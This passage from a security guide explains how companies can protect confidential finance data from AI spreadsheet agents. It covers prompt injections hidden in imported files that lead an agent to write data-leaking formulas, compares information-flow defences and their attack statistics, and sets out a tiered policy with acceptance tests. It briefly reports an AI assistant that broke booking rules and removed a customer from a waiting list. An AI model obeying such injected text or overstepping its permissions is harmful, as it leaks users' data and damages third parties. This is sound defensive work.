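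If a script can write back only values, the results stop updating when the analyst revises her growth rates. A company can keep most of the benefit of live formulas by also accepting formulas that use only functions from an allowlist, such as SUM and ROUND, none of which can contact a server. The comparison column needs only subtraction. The check must also cover custom functions that a formula calls, since one of those could contain a web request.

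Administrators can also stop Excel from loading external content. PromptArmor recommends that companies set such restrictions for all users and keep material from untrusted sources out of workbooks that hold sensitive data. Blocking external content covers formulas that agents wrote months ago and those that people paste in themselves, but it also breaks legitimate feeds of share prices or exchange rates.

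The company's Excel settings protect only its own computers. If the company sends the forecast to an outside auditor, the auditor's copy of Excel may run a formula that the company's computers would have blocked. If agents return only values, what they write stays harmless wherever the file goes. But that rule doesn't stop a bad formula that was already in the workbook, so there is a good case for using both measures.

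### Tracking where information goes

Both measures apply regardless of what a formula would reveal, so they block a request for today's exchange rate along with one that would leak the forecast. Information-flow tracking is meant to distinguish such requests by labelling data and carrying the labels through every calculation.

Each piece of content *x* gets two labels. Let *c(x)* be 1 if *x* is confidential and 0 if it is public. Let *u(x)* be 1 if *x* is untrusted, meaning that an outsider could have written it, and 0 if it is trusted. When a script or a model produces *z* from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label:

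*c(z) = max(c(x₁), …, c(xₙ))* and *u(z) = max(u(x₁), …, u(xₙ))*

Let *out(w)* be 1 if a proposed write *w* could cause a request to an outside address. The system refuses *w* if *c(w)* and *out(w)* are both 1.

A write's inputs have to include everything the model had read when it composed the write. Otherwise an agent could copy a confidential number into a formula as plain text, and the formula would not refer to any confidential cell. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels a model's output this way because nobody can trace precisely which parts of its input a model used.

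In the analyst's merge, the forecast is confidential and trusted, and the benchmark file is public and untrusted. The rule gives these results:

| Proposed write | What the agent has read | Label | Outside request? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that fetches an exchange rate | Only her request, which is public | Public, trusted | Yes | Allow |
| Benchmark rates as numbers | The benchmark file | Public, untrusted | No | Allow |
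| A formula that compares the growth rates | Both files | Confidential, untrusted | No | Allow, and label the new cells |
| A formula that loads an image from the web | Both files | Confidential, untrusted | Yes | Refuse |
| The same exchange-rate formula | Both files | Confidential, untrusted | Yes | Refuse |

The last refusal is a false alarm. The formula is harmless, but the system can't know that the forecast did not influence it.

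A more detailed version replaces "confidential" with a list of permitted readers. Data that combines two sources may go only to readers on both lists, and the system allows a write only if every recipient is on the resulting list. If the forecast's list includes the ledger, the monthly job can post its total there but can't send it to a stranger.

Costa and colleagues add a rule that an agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced it. Suppose the agent has used the benchmark rates to divide next quarter's revenue among the regions. Every figure it changed is now untrusted, and so is the sum, even though the control total fixes that sum at $84.0 million. The agent could not post the sum until a person, or a check the company relies on, had marked it as trusted again.

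Some systems combine the two rules and refuse an outbound request only if the content is both confidential and untrusted. This lets an agent that has read only trusted material send a confidential file on purpose. It blocks prompt injections, but an agent can still leak the file by picking the wrong recipient.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL is one of two systems from 2025 that are the usual reference points. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, explains how the original works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material. A separate interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks the company's rules before each action. Hidden text in the benchmark file could change a growth rate, but it couldn't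 add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the file.

Sources disagree about how much this reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks for systems of this kind on the same benchmark.

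Newer tests suggest that CaMeL reduces task success less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents that delegate work to one another. Across five models, it cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

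The few attacks that remained got through when one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. A version that passes such text through a separate channel stopped them all, but lowered average performance by a further 3.2 points. This matters if a spreadsheet agent hands work to a ledger agent. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so their results show how well CaMeL keeps an attacker from changing an agent's plan, but don't test the rule that would stop a confidential formula from leaking.

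FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because the agent can revise its plan while it works. It hides untrusted data in named variables, which the agent can pass along without reading. A quarantined model can answer questions about the data, and the system can restrict the answer to a fixed type. For example, the agent might ask whether the benchmark file covers Asia and accept only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction.

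No AgentDojo attacks succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on, or against an ordinary agent with labels and the same kind of rules. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The advantage of FIDES is that it usually completes more tasks under the rules. The table gives completion rates with GPT-4o without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
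|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES's completion rate averaged 8 points higher than that of the ordinary agent with rules, and the lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old. FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data. If an agent contacts one server when revenue rises and another when it falls, an observer could learn which happened without receiving any figures.

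### Newer systems

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its agent is given the rules in advance and can plan accordingly. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, whereas FIDES might need her approval for every later action based on that data. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, against 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across AgentDojo) but completed slightly fewer tasks. Endorsing the benchmark file would save the analyst many prompts, but it would be a mistake if she had overlooked the hidden text.

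FLOWSH is closer to generated scripts because it tracks whatever code an agent runs. It records which files the code reads and which servers it contacts, and it stores labels with the files, so they last from one session to the next. It holds file changes apart until it has checked them, and checks each outbound request before sending it. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge-work tasks, running each three times. They assumed the worst about attacks, namely that an attacker controls everything the model does once it has read the hidden text. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the results were:

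| Set-up | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH completed every task that involved only trusted data or only public data. It completed 22.2% of tasks that needed both confidential and untrusted data, as the analyst's merge does. That figure rose to 77.8% when an approver could allow exceptions, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed task. The approver was simulated and, unlike real reviewers, never made a mistake.

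FLOWSH would also probably miss the leak in the Claude for Excel case. In the tests, an agent that had read confidential and untrusted data could still save files in its working folder, and FLOWSH checks only the requests that code makes inside its sandbox. If one of those files is a workbook with a malicious formula, Excel will contact the server later, and FLOWSH won't check that request. Information-flow tracking can help with write-back only if the host application treats writing such a formula as an outbound request. CaMeL and FIDES would need the same rule for any action that fills a cell.

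### Labels that spread, and people who must assign them

Labels only become stricter, so a long session tends to end with everything labeled confidential and untrusted, which researchers call label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless somebody finds safe, automatic ways to relax labels.

Dividing the work among agents helps up to a point. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through teams of agents. The labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when only a few agents handled the sensitive steps. A company could apply this by giving the forecast to one agent and the currency lookups to another that never sees the forecast. No arrangement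 stopped the spread, and more connections between agents meant more to monitor. The simulation used no real models or office tasks, so it is better evidence of which arrangements help than of how much they help.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a result and drop the labels of the rest. In one test, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels but left out a necessary one in 3.9% of sessions. That may be acceptable for routine data, but for a forecast that could move the share price, it gives up the firm guarantee that is the main reason to use information-flow tracking.

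Somebody also has to assign the first labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the size of the labelled unit as an open problem. FLOWSH gives each file one label, so if a workbook held both the forecast and the benchmarks, the whole workbook would become confidential and untrusted. FIDES can label single fields, which suggests that labels for columns or cells are feasible, but nobody in an ordinary finance team would label thousands of cells by hand. The system could assign most labels by default, treating every company workbook as confidential and everything imported from outside as untrusted, and keep those labels attached when someone copies cells.

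The method probably works less well in practice than the published results suggest. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field where the benchmark places an attack. A company doesn't know where an attacker will hide text, and if somebody wrongly marks a supplier's comment as trusted, the method would let it through.

Values-only output and blocked external content need no labels, so they avoid label creep. They restrict the analyst's merge very little, because neither her comparison column nor her totals need the web. Labels become more attractive when an agent must fetch outside data and handle confidential figures in the same workbook, but FLOWSH did worst on tasks that mixed confidential and untrusted data. On present evidence, a company should start with the simple measures and add labels for workbooks where those measures block real work.

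### Counting before testing

A company can largely find out how often that happens by scanning its workbooks for functions that contact outside servers and noting which of those workbooks also hold confidential data. If only a few do, it can list them as exceptions to a ban on such functions, and labels would add little. If hundreds of forecasts and price lists depend on live feeds, a ban would disrupt a lot of work, and the case for labels would be much stronger.

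Choosing between the methods for those workbooks would require a trial. Researchers could give the same model the same tasks on copies of real workbooks and compare values-only output, an allowlist of functions, and cell-level labels, each with and without external content. They should plant prompt injections in some of the imported data and run their own server to detect leaks. The server would have to stay on for weeks while colleagues reopen the files on different machines, because a test that ended with the agent's session would miss the leaks in dispute.

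The researchers should count harmless formulas that each method refuses, as well as leaks and completed tasks. Finance employees who don't know where the injections are should assign the labels, and the cost should include their time.

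## A company policy worked through

The analyst's company can combine the five positions. It can isolate every generated script, then add narrower permissions, fixed operations, review and staging as the harm a script could do increases. The policy below is one way to do that, and a company with different records might add these controls at different points.

How much control a script needs depends on what data it reads, what it can change, and whether anyone is present when it runs. The company uses these factors to sort scripts into four tiers. When the factors call for different tiers, the script goes in the highest one. The lowest tier is for private calculations, which return a result only to the person who asked. The second is for scripts that change a shared workbook while the user is present. The third is for scheduled transformations, which change company data with nobody present.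 The top tier is for any script that can post to the ledger, whether or not anyone is present.

| | 1. Private calculation | 2. Shared workbook | 3. Scheduled transformation | 4. Ledger posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Container with no network connection | The same, with a copy of the workbook | New container or microVM for each run, connected only to the company's data store | As tier 3 for the calculation; a fixed operation posts the entry |
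| Permissions | Cells the user selects; no login | The copy and the files the user selects; no login | Its own identity, which can read named inputs and write one output | The calculation can only read the forecast; the posting operation's identity can post one type of entry |
| Permitted write-back | Values and images on a private sheet | Values, and formulas from an allowlist, in a stated range | Values in named columns | One month and one amount |
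| Review | Automated checks | Automated checks, then the user accepts the listed changes | Automated checks on every run; a colleague approves each version | Automated checks on every run; two colleagues separately approve each version, and one checks any unusual amount |
| Recovery | Discard the result | Restore the snapshot | Restore the last good output and rerun | An accountant reverses the entry; the ledger refuses duplicates |

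Software assigns each script a tier based on the permissions the script requests. The agent isn't allowed to choose the tier, because a prompt injection might lead it to describe a ledger script as a private calculation.

Python in Excel already comes close to tier 1. Current products are furthest from meeting tier 2, because Copilot edits the live workbook and the company can't choose where its code runs. For its most important workbooks, the company can make the live file read-only for analysts, give the agent a working copy, and have a small program apply the changes the user accepts. This also slows down people who edit by hand, so it makes sense only for files like the forecast.

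In tiers 3 and 4, an agent may write the script, but the scheduled run doesn't use an AI model. The same approved code runs every month. If an agent decided what to do each month, somebody would have to review its work every month.

### The analyst's two requests

The merge changes a shared workbook while the analyst is present, so it belongs in tier 2. The company splits the merge into two stages, as Wang and Zheng suggest, so the agent working on the forecast receives only known region names and growth rates from the benchmark file.

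Suppose the agent's first draft also opens last year's forecast for comparison and adds a picture that Excel would load from the web. The script can't open last year's file because its permissions cover only the working copy. The analyst may request access to it, but the agent can't grant itself access. The write-back check rejects the picture as an outbound request. The agent removes the file access and the picture, then resubmits the script.

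The new version is wrong because the benchmark's "Asia" includes Japan and the company's does not, but it passes every rule and the list of changes looks right to the analyst. The company can prepare for this by marking "Asia" on its region list as a name that outsiders define differently. The review screen then displays a question about which countries the outside figure covers. The analyst checks, finds a separate row for Asia without Japan, and switches to it before accepting the change. However, somebody has to add that mark, and may think of it only after the first such error.

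The monthly job goes straight to tier 4. In the agent's first draft, one script adds up the forecast, signs in to the ledger and posts the totals. The policy blocks this draft because the script is not allowed to hold the ledger's login. The agent then changes the script to return only a month and an amount, which go to the fixed posting operation.

Two colleagues review the job separately. One is an accountant, who would probably object that a forecast is not revenue, a distinction no sandbox can detect. Forecast totals belong in the part of the ledger that holds plans and budgets, not in the accounts the company uses to report its results. The company therefore limits the posting operation to a single planning account.

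The reviewers approve that exact version and an expected range for the total, within 5% of the previous month's. In March, a colleague's edit moves the total by 9%. The April run holds the entry and alerts the job's owner, who checks whether the edit was right before anything reaches the ledger.

### Inventory, owners and updates

The company needs an inventory of every script that employees save, share or schedule, because it can't apply these rules to scripts it doesn't know about. Each entry lists the script's owner, deputy, purpose, tier, identity, permissions, inputs, approved version and next review date. One-off scripts need only appear in the log.

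*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a similar register for agents. Companies should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and deny access to any unlisted ones. For scripts, the company can compare its inventory with the workflow tool's list of scheduled jobs. It should also check the inventory whenever an employee leaves, since some jobs run under their creator's identity.

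Review dates matter because access that was reasonable at first may not stay so. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

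The company should set its most important limits centrally, where users can't override them, and check those settings after every product change.

The policy also needs patching deadlines, which might reasonably be three days for any flaw that lets a script run code outside its sandbox and thirty days for lesser flaws. n8n disclosed sandbox escapes about once a month, so a company that updated every quarter would be exposed for much of the year. If the company misses the three-day deadline, it should suspend agents' right to edit workflows until it installs the fix.

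### What the logs record

The finance team has to be able to trace a strange entry in the ledger. The log should link the original request to the exact code, the permissions it had, the data it read and changed, and the approval. The two best-known spreadsheet plugins each record part of this.

OpenAI makes prompts and responses from ChatGPT for Excel available through its Compliance API, which companies use to collect records. OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that these records include the scripts, their permissions or the cells they changed, so a buyer should ask about those.

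Anthropic's Compliance API and Enterprise audit logs do not cover Claude for Excel. Enterprise customers and companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock can instead send detailed records to a server they run themselves. Team and individual plans provide no audit records, so a company on one of those plans should keep the plugin out of tier 2.

These records include the user's prompts, the document's address, and the scripts that Claude writes. (These are JavaScript, not macros.) By default, they don't include Claude's replies, which OpenAI's records do. Anthropic's technical documentation reveals several other gaps:

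- The log cuts off each script after 4,000 characters unless the company raises the limit, which can go up to 32,000. The thirty-line merge would probably fit, but a longer script could have a harmful line after the cut.
- The log shows whether a step needed approval when it started, but not whether the user saw a request or how she answered. It usually marks scripts as "deferred", even if they only read data. A refusal normally appears as a failed step, but a script that finished may have had the user's approval or may never have asked for it.
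- Claude's multiple-choice questions and the user's answers are missing. If Claude asks whether "Asia" includes Japan, nobody can later find out from the log what the analyst said.
- Every outside connector appears under the same generic name, so the log doesn't identify the service that supplied the data.
- When a company uses Claude through a cloud provider, the records often don't name the user, although the company can add a label for each person.

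The plugin sends these records from each user's browser. If an administrator enters an invalid server address, the plugin stops sending them without notifying the user, so the company should check that records arrive. Anthropic warns administrators that the records contain confidential prompts and figures. The company should therefore also restrict who can read them.

The plugin's log tab in the workbook helps colleagues follow its work, but it is weak evidence because the agent writes it and anyone who can edit the workbook can change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies not to give agents write access to the logs.

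Microsoft offers broader monitoring. Developers can add its Agent 365 tools to an agent. The tools then report sessions, tool calls and errors to administrators and send audit logs to Microsoft's security products. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can export similar records, according to a notice that the IT company itelio reposted.

The company still has to connect these records to the ledger. It can do this by giving each run a unique number, passing it to every system involved, and storing it with the ledger entry.

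### How to stop a script

A stop button is not enough, as the ChatGPT for Google Sheets attack showed. The company should be able to do four things quickly:

1. Pause the schedule and the queue, so that no new run starts and no waiting entry goes out.
2. End the running script and destroy its container.
3. Disable the job's identity and revoke its tokens.
4. Find out what the script has already changed, and restore or reverse it.

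Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* describes the third step for a chatbot that reads health data. If the developer disables the chatbot's identity, the chatbot gets no new tokens and its tool calls fail, but the rest of the app keeps working. A token issued earlier might remain valid until it expires, so the company has to check that revoking it works.

At least two people should be able to carry out the procedure at any hour, because the analyst may be on holiday when her job goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends holding drills, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

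The company shouldn't rely on the agent to repair the damage. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. An accountant should therefore practise reversing a ledger entry before the monthly job goes live.

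### Acceptance tests

The company can test these controls with harmless marker data, such as an invented region called "Testland" with revenue of $7,777,777. The marker appears nowhere in real records, so staff can search for it in places it shouldn't be. For the tests, the company also needs a copy of the forecast, a test ledger and its own web server.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An agent merges an ordinary benchmark file | The merge finishes, with the right rates in the right rows |
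| A script tries to contact the test server | The server receives nothing, and the log shows the refusal |
| A script returns a formula that would load a picture from the test server | The check rejects the formula, and the server receives nothing even when a colleague reopens the workbook a week later |
| A script tries to open a second workbook outside its permissions | Access fails, and the permissions stay the same |
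| A hidden note in the benchmark file asks for the marker in an unused cell | The marker does not appear in the forecast |
| A script changes one approved figure by $1 | The system rejects the whole change, and the live forecast stays as it was |
| Someone alters one character of the approved ledger script | The job does not run, and its owner gets an alert |
| The ledger job runs twice in one month | The test ledger contains one entry |
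| Staff stop a slow script halfway through | It ends within five minutes, its token no longer works, and the next run does not start |
| A script longer than 4,000 characters has the marker in its last line | Staff can find the marker in the log, along with the request, permissions and approval |

The first test matters because a system that blocked everything would pass most of the others. For the tests of forbidden actions, staff should submit the bad script themselves rather than wait for an agent to misbehave. If the agent never does, the sandbox goes untested. The company should repeat the tests after every major update and close a tier if one of its tests fails.

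### Binding duties and advice

The clearest binding duties come from financial law. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and securities law requires the company to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. These laws make the company responsible for its figures, so a spreadsheet used to prepare the accounts needs effective controls whether a person or an agent wrote its formulas. Neither law prescribes a sandbox for scripts.

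Those controls might not cover the analyst's planning entry, but they might cover her forecast, because accountants use forecasts to work out some reported figures, such as any loss in value of a business the company bought. If her forecast is used this way, an auditor may want evidence that the controls worked, including who approved each version and what the checks found. The person who prepares an entry should not approve it, so the analyst can't be one of the two reviewers. Companies in other countries should check their own rules.

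The strictest recommendation in the cybersecurity guidance for ordinary companies is that they use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It comes from the guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Taken literally, it would rule out any use of agents on the forecast. Running fixed code in the monthly job reduces the conflict, but the merge still exposes confidential figures to an agent. A company that goes ahead should record who accepted that risk. The guide also recommends that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

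OWASP (2025), a non-profit software security group, lists the ten most serious risks for applications that use agents. One is unexpected code execution, where an agent generates or runs unsafe code. Velida quotes OWASP's advice to "separate code generation from execution with validation gates", which tiers 2 to 4 do. Another risk on the list is people trusting an agent too much. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant claims to have verified it. This is another reason to show the ledger reviewers the results of the company's own checks.

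Following an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they may also apply to companies that use them. The practices support several parts of this policy, including minimal access, a network allowlist with a monitored gateway, and a fast way to shut an agent down. But the agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that nobody told the agent to take, and a prompt injection counts as an instruction, so a company that uses the definition should record injections separately.

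More specific US standards are unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes sets of security controls for single agents and for teams of agents, but the only outline released so far covers predictive AI. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. After reading the public comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems are ones identity systems have had for decades. A company therefore has little reason to wait before giving the ledger job its own identity.

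Logging practices are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection as future work, along with how to divide responsibilities among the companies that develop, deploy and use these systems. Until that work is done, the finance team should make sure its contracts entitle it to the records it needs.

### Staff who go around the rules

Strict rules may push employees to tools the company can't see. An analyst with a deadline could upload the forecast to a personal chatbot account, where none of the tiers applies. The analyst might even use the same plugin under a personal login, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their Excel plugins to individuals.

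Some indirect evidence supports this objection. In the test by Kim and colleagues, an agent completed half as many tasks in a strict sandbox as in one that allowed everything. An employee whose approved tool completes half as many tasks has a good reason to try another. However, the test was of agents, not employees, so it doesn't measure how many people would switch. A survey that counted unapproved use wouldn't settle the question either, since some people use unapproved tools out of habit or because their employer offers nothing else.

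The company can check its own records for signs that staff are using unapproved tools. If tier 2 requests fall after a new rule but the finance team's workload doesn't, some staff may have switched. The company can also run an anonymous survey asking staff which tool they last used for a spreadsheet and why. Staff would answer more honestly if the company promised not to punish anyone who admits to using an unapproved tool.

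The best protection is probably to make the approved route quicker. Tier 1 has no approval prompts for this reason, and most everyday calculations should fit there. The company should answer requests for exceptions within a day. If the checks keep blocking the same harmless request, such as a lookup of the daily exchange rate, the company should add a fixed operation that supplies the rate. It can then turn off employees' access to Microsoft's plugin store and install the approved plugin itself. That won't stop someone from copying figures into a website on a personal phone, but fewer people will bother if the approved tool does what they need.
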